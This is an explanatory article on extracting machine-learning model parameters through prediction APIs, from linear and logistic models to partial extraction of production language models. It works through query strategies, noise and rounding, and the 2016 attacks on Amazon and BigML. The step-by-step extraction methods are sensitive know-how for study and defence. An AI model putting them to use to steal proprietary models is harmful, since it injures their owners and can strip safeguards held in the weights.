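# Extracting model parameters through an API: from linear models to production language models

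## What it means to extract a model's parameters

A trained machine-learning model is a mathematical function. It uses fixed arithmetic to compute an output from an input, such as an image, a row of figures or a passage of text. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, which are called the model's parameters or weights. A very small model might predict the price of a house as w₁ × floor area + w₂ × age + b, where the parameters are w₁, w₂ and b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight in a neural network as the strength of a connection between two nodes. Large language models have billions of weights. Anyone who has all of them and knows the architecture (the arrangement of the arithmetic) can compute everything the model computes.

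Parameter extraction is the attempt to work out a model's parameters from its answers alone, using ordinary algebra. If the house-price model returns 300,000 for a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, then its weights w₁ and w₂ and its bias b satisfy 100w₁ + 20w₂ + b = 300,000. This is one equation in three unknowns, and querying more houses gives more equations. Larger models give much more complicated equations, and much of the work is finding inputs that make them solvable.

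The answers come through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends an input over the internet, and the company's servers run the model and send back an output, usually for a fee. A query is one input together with its answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that such interfaces allow only this exchange and disclose neither architecture nor parameters. The alternative is an open-weight release, in which the developer lets anyone download the parameters.

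Companies keep parameters secret first of all because they are expensive to produce. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) put the cost of one training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters at 61,000 US dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. Secrecy also matters for safety, because many safeguards reside in the weights themselves and a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. An attacker with a faithful copy can also use it to prepare attacks on the original, for instance by computing inputs that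 fool it.

Most of these reasons concern the complete set of parameters. Someone who recovers a single layer cannot run or sell the model, but that layer may reveal design details the company meant to withhold.

### How much the user can see

Security researchers sort access to a model into three levels, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines roughly as follows. With black-box access, a user can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. With white-box access, a user can see the whole system, including the weights, the activations (intermediate values the model computes on the way to an output) and the gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes). Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, a user might know every layer of a model except the last because the developer built it on top of a public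 one.

Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word as grey-box information, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not its weights. Papers on extraction tend to call an attack black-box if it uses only what the API returns to an ordinary customer, whatever that includes. This is the sense that matters for parameter extraction, but it covers very different interfaces. An API that returns only text and one that also returns a list of probabilities are both black boxes, though a query to the second yields much more information.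 Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services* that the interface of a commercial language model likewise determines how much an adversary can observe.

Extraction in this sense also excludes attacks that exploit the model's implementation or the hardware it runs on. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker learns nothing from response times or other implementation details. Other researchers have recovered a network's weights from the power consumption of the chip that ran it. This is a real threat to devices that an attacker can physically access, but it is a different problem from extraction through an API.

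### Three things an attacker might want

Suppose a company's image classifier labels dogs correctly, except that it mistakes most huskies for wolves. An attacker might want a model that labels animals about as well. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal task accuracy. It is the easiest goal because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the mistake about huskies, and is more accurate without it.

A second attacker wants a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including any wrong ones. Jagielski and colleagues use the word fidelity for agreement on a chosen range of inputs, such as ordinary photographs of animals, and functional equivalence for agreement on every possible input, including random noise. Attackers usually pursue accuracy or fidelity through functional copying, also called distillation, in which they collect many of the original's answers and train a new model to imitate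 them. A company that copies a rival's language model this way does not learn its parameters.

Functional equivalence is much harder to achieve, and in the worst case infeasible. A network can output zero almost everywhere and something else in one tiny region, which an attacker can find only by luck. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if each input feature can take p values, there are two-layer networks with a width of 3k neurons whose extraction takes on the order of p^k queries. For image pixels p is 256, so extracting a network 12 neurons wide (k = 4) could require about four billion queries. Training does not normally produce such networks, but the theorem shows that any efficient extraction method has to assume something about its target.

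The third goal is to recover the parameters themselves. This lets the attacker inspect the model's inner workings, and recovering all the parameters also gives the attacker a functionally equivalent model. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters but consider partial recovery a genuine concern. Even for a tiny network, recovery has a limit that more queries cannot remove.

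### Why recovery is only "up to symmetries"

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and adds a number called a bias. If the result is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, t). The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two:

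f(x) = 4 · max(0, x − 1) + 5 · max(0, 2x + 3)

At x = 2 the first neuron contributes 4 and the second 35, so the output is 39. Listed by neuron as (weight, bias, outgoing weight), the parameters are (1, −1, 4) and (2, 3, 5). Swapping the neurons changes the list to (2, 3, 5) and (1, −1, 4), but the output stays the same at every x because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. An outsider who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which neuron the company's file lists first.

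A change to the parameters that leaves every output the same is a symmetry. Swapping neurons is one kind, and ReLU networks have a second. Multiplying the first neuron's weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 turns its term into 0.4 · max(0, 10x − 10), which equals 4 · max(0, x − 1) for every x. Any positive number works in place of 10. Queries can determine only where each neuron switches on and how much slope it adds to the output from there. The first neuron adds slope 4 from x = 1 and the second adds slope 10 from x = −1.5, so queries can recover four numbers, while the company's file holds six.

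The ambiguity grows quickly with size. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each neuron's scale is also free. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, among a class of smooth maps called "quasianalytic", only reordering and positive rescaling preserve a ReLU network's function for every setting of its parameters. Individual networks can have more freedom. For example, if a neuron never switches on for any permitted input, its outgoing weight could be anything.

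*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the different symmetries of other network designs. Two consecutive linear layers with no ReLU between them allow an especially wide range of equivalent parameters, because inserting any invertible matrix after the first layer and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged.

Recovering parameters "up to symmetries" means recovering one member of a family of parameter sets that all compute the same function. Any member of the family works equally well for running the model, but a number-by-number comparison with the company's file will fail until someone applies the symmetry that maps one set to the other.

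### Linear independence, rank and singular values

Symmetries limit what an attacker can learn from queries in principle. In practice, the attacker also needs to know whether a new query adds information to the earlier ones, and can check this with linear algebra.

The rows of a matrix are linearly independent when none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains, and counting columns gives the same number. The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. If an attacker sends these rows as inputs to a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the first output is w₁ + 2w₂ and the second is double that, so the two queries give only one independent equation for the weights.

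Computers round numbers, and rounding can change a matrix's rank. If the 4 becomes 4.001, the rows are independent and the rank is 2, although the second row still adds almost nothing new. Singular value decomposition (SVD) handles such cases by factoring any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are called singular values, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. The original matrix squashes a circle of radius 1 into a line segment that reaches 5 units either way from the centre, so its singular values are 5 and 0. Changing the 4 to 4.001 makes them about 5.0008 and 0.0002.

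The second value is tiny compared with the first because it is only rounding error. To decide which singular values to treat as rounding error, Carlini and colleagues sort them in descending order, find the largest ratio between neighbours, and count the values before that drop. This count, called the numerical rank, is an estimate that works well when the drop is steep.

### From a hidden vector to probabilities

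A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of v entries. All of the model's layers except the last convert a prompt p into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p). The length h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a matrix W with v rows and h columns, one row per token. Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives each token a raw score, called its logit. Normally, v is much larger than h. In Meta's first LLaMA models, according to Carlini and colleagues, h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, while v was 32,000.

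As a small example, let h = 2 and v = 3, let the hidden vector be (1, 2), and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first logit is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, and the other two are 2 and 3. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and divides each result by their total, 30.19. The three tokens get probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

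APIs that report probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, or logprobs, which here are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41. Neighbouring logprobs differ by exactly 1, just as the logits did. Softmax removes the logits' overall level, so logits of 101, 102 and 103 would have produced the same probabilities. This is a symmetry too, so a full set of logprobs determines the logits except for one constant added to them all. An outsider learns far less from a single token sampled from the same probabilities.

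How much anyone can extract thus depends on the interface as well as the model. The same four questions apply to a house-price formula and a commercial chatbot: what the API returns, how many queries the method needs, which parameters it recovers, and what remains undetermined no matter how many queries it makes. A method may recover only part of a model. In 2024, for example, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, up to a symmetry, but none of the earlier layers.

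## A linear model recovered from d queries

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. With d features, it computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, or w·x for short. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models remain common in regulated fields like banking, where transparency rules favour models that people can read. They are also the easiest models to extract. If the API returns exact values and accepts any input, an attacker can recover all d weights with d queries, and cannot be sure of them with fewer.

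### Why d queries are enough

The attacker chooses d inputs, writes them as the rows of a square matrix X, and lists the model's answers in a vector y. Each answer gives a linear equation in the weights w, and together they form the system Xw = y. If the rows are linearly independent, X has an inverse, and w = X⁻¹y.

Only one set of weights can fit. If w and w′ both fit, then X(w − w′) = 0, so the columns of X, multiplied by the entries of w − w′, add up to zero. X has d independent rows, so its rank is d and its d columns are also independent. Independent columns add up to zero only when every coefficient is zero, so w = w′. The true weights fit because the API used them to compute its answers, so the solution must be the true weights. It has none of the ambiguity that reordering and rescaling create in a ReLU network.

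Take a model with d = 2 and w = (3, −2). The attacker doesn't know w, sends (1, 2) and (2, 1), and receives −1 and 4:

w₁ + 2w₂ = −1
2w₁ + w₂ = 4

Doubling the first equation gives 2w₁ + 4w₂ = −2. Subtracting the second leaves 3w₂ = −6, so w₂ = −2, and the first equation gives w₁ = 3.

An attacker who only wants predictions doesn't need to solve for the weights. The input (3, 3) is the sum of the two queries, so its output is the sum of their answers, −1 + 4 = 3. *Costly Zero Order Oracle*, a paper on learning what a customer will pay from yes-or-no purchases, describes the natural approach as finding the value at d independent points, then expressing any other input as a combination of them.

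Zhao and colleagues' systematic survey classes methods like this as equation-solving attacks. The method also works on some models that are not linear in their inputs. These include logistic regression, whose reported probabilities can be converted into linear equations, and models that are linear in features the attacker can compute. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the method is efficient because the attacker can choose every query in advance and send them all in one batch, and because the number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

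### Why fewer are not

Suppose the attacker has sent only m queries, with m smaller than d. In d dimensions there is always a non-zero vector u at right angles to all m of them, so that u·x = 0 for each query x. For any number t, the weights w + tu then give

(w + tu)·x = w·x + t(u·x) = w·x.

All of these infinitely many candidates return exactly the answers the attacker saw. In the example above, the answer to the single query (1, 2) is consistent with the weights (3 + 2t, −2 − t) for every t. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either. Since w and w + tu give the same answers, the attacker would have sent both models the same queries and been unable to tell them apart.

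After m independent queries, the attacker knows the output at every input that is a linear combination of those queries, but nothing about the output at any other input. For example, the answer −1 at (1, 2) fixes the output at (2, 4) as −2. At (1, 0), the candidates return 3 + 2t, which can be any number.

This lower bound assumes that the weights could be any real numbers. An attacker who knows more about the weights may need fewer queries. If the attacker knows that both weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the single query (1, 10) is enough. For example, an answer of 73 can only mean w = (3, 7).

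It also assumes that each answer is one number. Some lenders offer counterfactual explanations, which give a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Each explanation contains d numbers. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 0 under w = (3, −2), and an applicant at (1, 2) scores −1. The nearest point with a score of 0, by straight-line distance, is (16/13, 24/13). The suggested change is therefore (3/13, −2/13), which is proportional to w because the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. Otto and colleagues prove that for smooth distances like this one, a single counterfactual always reveals the decision boundary, but it determines the weights only up to a common scale. With other distances, such as the sum of the absolute changes to each feature, their method needs up to d + 1 counterfactuals.

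### Adding an intercept

Most linear models in use also add a constant, the intercept or bias b, so that f(x) = w·x + b and there are d + 1 unknowns. If we append a 1 to every input and treat b as its weight, this reduces to the case already solved. The theorem then implies that d + 1 queries are necessary, and that they suffice if the extended inputs are linearly independent.

For the original inputs, this condition means that the d + 1 points must be in general position. With two features, the three points must not lie on one line, and with three features, the four points must not lie in one plane. Published statements of the condition are sometimes loose. Tramèr and colleagues ask for d + 1 linearly independent inputs, which is impossible for vectors of length d unless one counts the attached 1. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) requires d independent points and any other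 point, which is too weak a condition. If the first two queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third at (0.5, 0.5) returns the average of their answers, whatever the weights are.

The simplest choice that works is the origin and the unit vectors. Take a model with three features:

| Query | Answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 7 | b = 7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | w₁ = 10 − 7 = 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | w₂ = 5 − 7 = −2 |
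| (0, 0, 1) | 7.5 | w₃ = 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 |

Any input x can serve as the base point, not just the origin. For any step δ, f(x + δ) − f(x) = w·δ, because the intercept cancels. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) use these differences to recover the weights of a linear function one at a time, before turning to networks with ReLU layers. They count d queries for the linear case, but recovering the intercept as well takes d + 1.

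This is useful when an API would reject a house of zero square metres. Suppose the house-price model returns 300,000 for a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, 302,500 when only the area changes, to 101, and 299,000 when only the age changes, to 21. Each extra square metre therefore adds 2,500 to the price, and each extra year of age subtracts 1,000. For the original house, area contributes 250,000 and age contributes −20,000, so the intercept is 70,000.

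### Random inputs

An attacker can choose the queries at random. If the features can take any value in a continuous range, d random inputs are linearly independent with probability 1. In three dimensions, for example, the first two inputs span a plane, which has no volume, so the probability that the third lands on it is zero. The same argument applies to each new input in d dimensions, because fewer than d vectors span a region with no volume. With an intercept, d + 1 random inputs are in general position for the same reason.

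Random queries are more likely to be redundant when features have only a few possible values. If each of two features is 1 or −1 at random, the second query has a 50% chance of being either the first query or its negative, in which case it adds no information. The risk becomes negligible only when there are many features. *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2013) gives an upper bound of cᵈ, for a constant c below 1, on the probability that d such queries with d features are linearly dependent. An attacker can check the rank of X before sending any queries and replace any redundant rows.

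### When the API restricts the inputs

Drawing new inputs doesn't help if all permitted inputs lie in the same lower-dimensional subspace. Let S be the span of the permitted inputs, the set of all their linear combinations. The weight vector is the sum of a part w_S in S and a part perpendicular to S. The perpendicular part contributes zero to the output for every permitted input, so no query can detect it. Queries can therefore recover only w_S, which requires as many linearly independent inputs as S has dimensions.

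Suppose that feature 2 always repeats feature 1, so that every permitted input has the form (t, t). With w = (3, −2), the model returns 3t − 2t = t. The attacker learns that the two weights add up to 1, but (3, −2), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which is w_S, all fit. All three match the model exactly on permitted inputs, so any of them is enough for an attacker who wants free predictions. But the attacker cannot tell how the model treats each feature, since even the sign of the second weight is unknown.

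One-hot encoding causes the same problem less obviously. To use a category such as colour in a linear model, developers commonly give each colour its own feature and set exactly one of them to 1. Red becomes (1, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0) and green (0, 0, 1). If the model also has an intercept, adding 5 to all three colour weights and subtracting 5 from the intercept changes no output, because every permitted input contains exactly one colour. Each further category, such as size, allows another adjustment of this kind. A model with three colours, two sizes and an intercept has six parameters, but queries can determine only four independent combinations of them.

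How the API treats incomplete inputs can undo the restriction. Tramèr and colleagues found that Amazon's prediction service encoded categories this way by default, which made it difficult to build a system of equations with a single solution. But when a user left a feature out, the service set all of that feature's encoded values to 0. A query with only one feature filled in therefore gave an equation whose only unknowns were one weight and the intercept.

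### Rounded answers and the condition number

So far the answers have been exact, but a real API rounds them, and some providers might add noise on purpose. How much this reduces the accuracy of the recovered parameters depends on which inputs the attacker chose.

With w = (3, −2) again, suppose the attacker sends (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). These inputs are linearly independent, so the exact answers, 1 and 0.98, would give the right weights. But if the API rounds to one decimal place, both answers become 1.0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. Both weights are off by 2, although rounding changed only one answer, by 0.02.

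The trouble is the division by 0.01, which multiplies any error in the difference between the answers by 100. The condition number of X measures this sensitivity in general. It is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, κ = s_max/s_min. If e is the list of errors in the answers and ŵ is the attacker's solution, then

‖ŵ − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ κ · ‖e‖ / ‖y‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In words, the relative error in the weights is at most κ times the relative error in the answers. For the two nearly parallel queries, the singular values are about 2.005 and 0.005, so κ is about 402. For the earlier pair, (1, 2) and (2, 1), they are 3 and 1, and κ is 3. Unit vectors give κ = 1, the lowest possible value. If the model has no intercept, rounding to one decimal place then shifts each recovered weight by at most 0.05.

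If the API accepts large inputs, the attacker can reduce the error further by sending (100, 0) instead of (1, 0). The API then returns a rounded value of 100w₁, and dividing it by 100 leaves an error of at most 0.0005. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places therefore offers a linear model little protection unless the API also limits the range of inputs. Rounding to a fixed number of significant figures is harder to get around because the error grows with the answer.

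Random queries are less reliable here than they were with exact answers. Gregoratti and Maran (2020), in *Least singular value and condition number of a square random matrix*, prove that if an attacker draws exactly d queries independently from the same distribution, the expected condition number κ is infinite, whatever the distribution. The average is infinite because of rare draws in which the queries are almost linearly dependent, but most draws are usable. The attacker can also compute κ before sending any queries, since it depends only on the inputs, and draw again if it is too high.

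Using more than d queries greatly improves the conditioning. According to *Some problems in asymptotic convex geometry and random matrices*, when the features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the singular values for n queries lie roughly between √n − √d and √n + √d. At n = d the lower figure is zero, but the smallest singular value is typically around 1/√d. For a model with 100 features, 100 random queries give singular values from around 0.1 to around 20, and a condition number in the hundreds. With 400 queries the range is about 10 to 30, and the condition number drops to about 3.

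### Extra queries and least squares

With more queries than unknowns and imperfect answers, usually no set of weights satisfies every equation. The standard remedy is least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of the squared mismatches, ‖Xw − y‖², as small as possible. If X has n rows and rank d, the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. When n = d this reduces to X⁻¹y.

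One well-chosen query can fix the failed example. If the attacker adds the query (2, −1), the API returns 8.0, and least squares on the three rounded answers (1.0, 1.0 and 8.0) gives w ≈ (3.003, −1.993) instead of (1, 0). The third query helps because the first two point in nearly the same direction.

The size of the remaining error follows from the formula. Write the answers as y = Xw + e. Substituting this into the solution gives ŵ = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, so the error in the weights is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe. If the errors in the answers are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the covariance matrix of ŵ is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and the expected squared error is

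E‖ŵ − w‖² = σ²(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + … + 1/s_d²),

where s₁ to s_d are the singular values of X. One small singular value is enough to make the whole sum large.

For the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) the sum is 2. For (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) it is about 40,200. Repeating every query r times divides the expected squared error by r, and so the typical error by √r, but choosing better directions takes far fewer queries. An attacker using the nearly parallel pair would have to send each query about 20,000 times to match the accuracy of sending each unit vector once.

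Averaging works only if the noise changes from query to query. With rounding, the same input always produces the same answer, so repeating a query adds no information. The attacker has to vary the inputs instead, so that some answers round up and others down. The rounding errors then often behave much like independent noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 when the API rounds to one decimal place. A provider that adds noise can also block averaging over repeated queries by always adding the same noise to the same input.

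Tramèr and colleagues tested how much precision a provider would have to remove to hinder extraction. They used classifiers that return several probabilities, which are closely related to linear models. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attacker still did far better than with class labels alone.

### Several outputs

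A linear model can return k numbers instead of one, for instance a score for each of k products. Its weights then form a k × d matrix A with one row per output, and f(x) = Ax. Extracting A takes no more queries than extracting a single row, because each query gives an equation for every row. If the attacker writes the answers as the rows of a d × k matrix Y, then Y = XAᵀ, so Aᵀ = X⁻¹Y.

Suppose the rows of A are (3, −2) and (1, 4). The queries (1, 2) and (2, 1) now return (−1, 9) and (4, 6). The first entries, −1 and 4, are the same as before and give the first row, (3, −2). The second entries give w₁ + 2w₂ = 9 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 6, whose solution is the second row, (1, 4). Querying with unit vectors avoids solving equations, because the i-th unit vector returns the i-th column of A.

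The lower bound doesn't change either, because with fewer than d queries there is still a nonzero vector u at right angles to all of them, and adding any multiple of u to any row of A leaves every answer the same. A model with 50 features and 1,000 outputs has 50,000 weights, and the attacker needs exactly 50 queries to recover them. If each output has its own intercept, one more query recovers all 1,000 intercepts.

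## Linear classifiers on commercial prediction services in 2016

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were offering machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could send new cases for prediction. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for predictions. Many of these models were classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. With each predicted class, the services returned a confidence value, the probability the model gave to that class, which Amazon reported to 16 significant digits.

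With that much precision, a confidence value is almost as useful to an attacker as the raw output of a linear model. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on the live Amazon and BigML services. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the affected companies in February 2016, six months before publication.

### From a confidence to a linear equation

The simplest of these classifiers is logistic regression, which every service they reviewed supported. It computes a linear score z = w·x + b and converts it into a probability:

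p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, large positive scores give p near 1, and large negative scores give p near 0. The model predicts the positive class when p is above 0.5, that is, when the score is above 0. The inputs with a score of 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane in general.

An attacker can undo the conversion. Since 1 − p = e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), dividing p by 1 − p leaves eᶻ, and taking logarithms gives

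ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The left side is a number the attacker can compute from the answer, and the right side is linear in the unknowns. As with a linear model that has an intercept, d + 1 queries in general position are therefore necessary and sufficient. Take a classifier with w = (3, −2) and b = −1:

| Query | Confidence p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.268941 | −1 | b = −1 |
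| (1, 0) | 0.880797 | 2 | w₁ = 2 + 1 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.047426 | −3 | w₂ = −3 + 1 = −2 |

Tramèr and colleagues first tried this on their own computers, with logistic regressions trained on six data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average. The most it took was 113, for a model that classifies mushrooms by 112 features. Each copy predicted the same class as the original on every tested input, and its probabilities differed from the original's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents.

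### More than two classes

With c classes, the model has a weight vector wᵢ and an intercept bᵢ for each class, and softmax turns the c scores into probabilities. The ratio of any two probabilities is again simple, because the total that softmax divides by cancels:

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

This equation contains only differences between classes, so adding the same vector to every wᵢ, or the same number to every bᵢ, changes no probability. For example, a two-class softmax with weight vectors (4, −1) and (1, 1) gives the same probabilities as one with (3, −2) and (0, 0). The attacker can therefore set one class's parameters to zero and solve for the remaining (c − 1)(d + 1) numbers. The company's file holds c(d + 1) numbers, but the extra d + 1 don't affect any output.

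Each answer gives c − 1 independent equations, one for each remaining class, so d + 1 queries are still enough. Tramèr and colleagues used more because they treated the softmax equations as non-linear and fitted the parameters numerically, much as in training a model. They used one query per parameter, or c(d + 1) in total. For a five-class model of census data with 105 features, that meant 530 queries, whereas solving with logarithms would have required 106 exact answers. The copy matched the original on every tested input. With half as many queries, it still matched on 99.96% of the test set.

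Some classifiers instead use one-versus-rest, which trains a separate logistic regression for each class and divides the resulting probabilities by their total. The ratios of these probabilities don't reduce to linear equations, so numerical fitting is the natural method. It also succeeded with 530 queries on the census data.

### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

On the live services, the extracted models agreed with the originals on all tested inputs:

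| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

Waiting for predictions took up most of the extraction time. Each prediction took about a tenth of a second from Amazon and half a second from BigML. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the first model cost 7 cents to extract and the second cost 15 cents.

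The Digits model sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features. Extracting it took 650 queries, one for each of its 10 × 65 parameters. The Adult model predicts a person's income class from census records. It has only two classes, but extracting it took more than twice as many queries because Amazon transformed the inputs before passing them to the model.

One of these transformations is quantile binning, which replaces a number with the range it falls in. AWS's *Data Transformations Reference* gives the example of a customer's account age, which may not have a linear relationship to the chance of buying a book. The service sorts the training values into 5 to 1,000 equally full bins, and the model learns a separate weight for each bin. As the account age rises, the score stays constant within a bin and jumps at its edge. An attacker who doesn't know the edges cannot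 write down the equations.

Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time and watching for a change in the confidence. If the answers at two values differ, there is an edge between them, and testing the midpoint shows which half to search next. Ten such steps narrow an edge down to about a thousandth of the feature's range. They then applied the encoding on their own computer and solved for the weights, reusing answers from the search. The one-hot encoding of categories was easier to handle because Amazon treated missing features as zeros. A model called Circles has two numeric features, so three queries would have been enough without binning, but with binning the attack took 278.

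Other transformations require no extra work from the attacker. If a service subtracts 40 from an age, divides by 10 and applies a weight of 3, the result is 0.3 × age − 12. The attacker recovers a weight of 0.3 and an intercept shifted by −12 without needing to know about the rescaling. Amazon's documentation didn't describe every step, so the attackers guessed how the service worked, extracted a model based on that guess, and checked whether its predictions matched the service's.

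Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a loan applicant's savings exceed some threshold, and the results lead to an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence. The confidence depends on the training examples that reached that leaf and isn't a continuous function of the input, so the attacker can't find the thresholds by solving equations. But the confidence can identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, notes when the confidence changes, and finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Inputs on the other side of a threshold lead to new leaves, and the search continues until none are left.

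Different leaves of a decision tree sometimes return the same label and confidence. The Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked, has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of the two. When the attackers submitted only complete inputs, their copy agreed with the tree on 92% of the test set. BigML also accepted incomplete inputs and answered from the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed. This let the attackers map the tree from the top down and recover it fully.

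BigML replied on its blog, in *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), that none of its users were then charging others for predictions and that owners could download their own models anyway. It added that an owner who wanted to sell predictions could charge enough to make copying too expensive, or combine many trees, which the exact method couldn't handle. BigML also said it could detect and slow down a systematic search. These points are fair for trees on BigML but less reassuring for logistic regression. A few dozen random inputs don't look like a search, and a price high enough to deter someone from buying 41 predictions would also deter most honest customers.

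Extraction can also reduce the number of queries other attacks need. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed a particular person. Through an API, this attack needed about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the API again.

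### When the service returns only the label

The obvious defence is to stop reporting confidences. The attacker then learns only which side of the decision boundary each input is on, that is, whether w·x + b is positive, so each query gives an inequality instead of an equation.

Lowd and Meek (2005) had already described a method for this case in *Adversarial Learning*, which studied how easily a spammer could discover what a spam filter checks for. The attacker starts with one input of each class and changes the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. The attacker then finds a point on the boundary between the last two inputs by repeated halving.

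Suppose the classifier with w = (3, −2) and b = −1 now returns only labels. It labels (0, 0) negative and (1, 0) positive, so w₁ is positive and the boundary crosses the first axis between 0 and 1. It labels (0.5, 0) positive, so the crossing is below 0.5. It labels (0.25, 0) negative and (0.375, 0) positive, which narrows the range further. After ten halvings, the attacker knows that the crossing, which is actually at 1/3, lies between 0.3330 and 0.3340.

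On the second axis, (0, 1) is negative, like the origin, but (0, −1) is positive. Ten more halvings locate the crossing near −1/2. The score is 0 at both crossings, so

w₁/3 + b = 0
−w₂/2 + b = 0,

and therefore w₁ = −3b and w₂ = 2b. Since the origin is negative, b is negative too. Setting b = −1 gives w = (3, −2), but b = −10 and w = (30, −20) fit equally well. Multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number never changes the sign of a score, so no number of labels can determine the scale.

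The scale matters only to someone who wants the probabilities. At (1, 0), the original model gives its predicted class a probability of 88%, while the version with parameters ten times as large gives it more than 99.9999%. A spammer wouldn't need the scale, because both models block the same messages. A lender's competitor who wanted to learn how likely each applicant is to repay would need it, because without it they could only rank the applicants.

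The attack took 24 queries, counting the four starting labels, compared with three when the service reported confidences. The procedure is much the same with more features. Lowd and Meek start from a point near the boundary, set the first non-zero weight to 1 or −1, and step one unit away from the boundary along that feature. For every other feature, they measure how far they must move along it to flip the label. If the distance is t, the size of the weight is about 1/t. Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the label, so the attacker has to decide how far to search before giving up.

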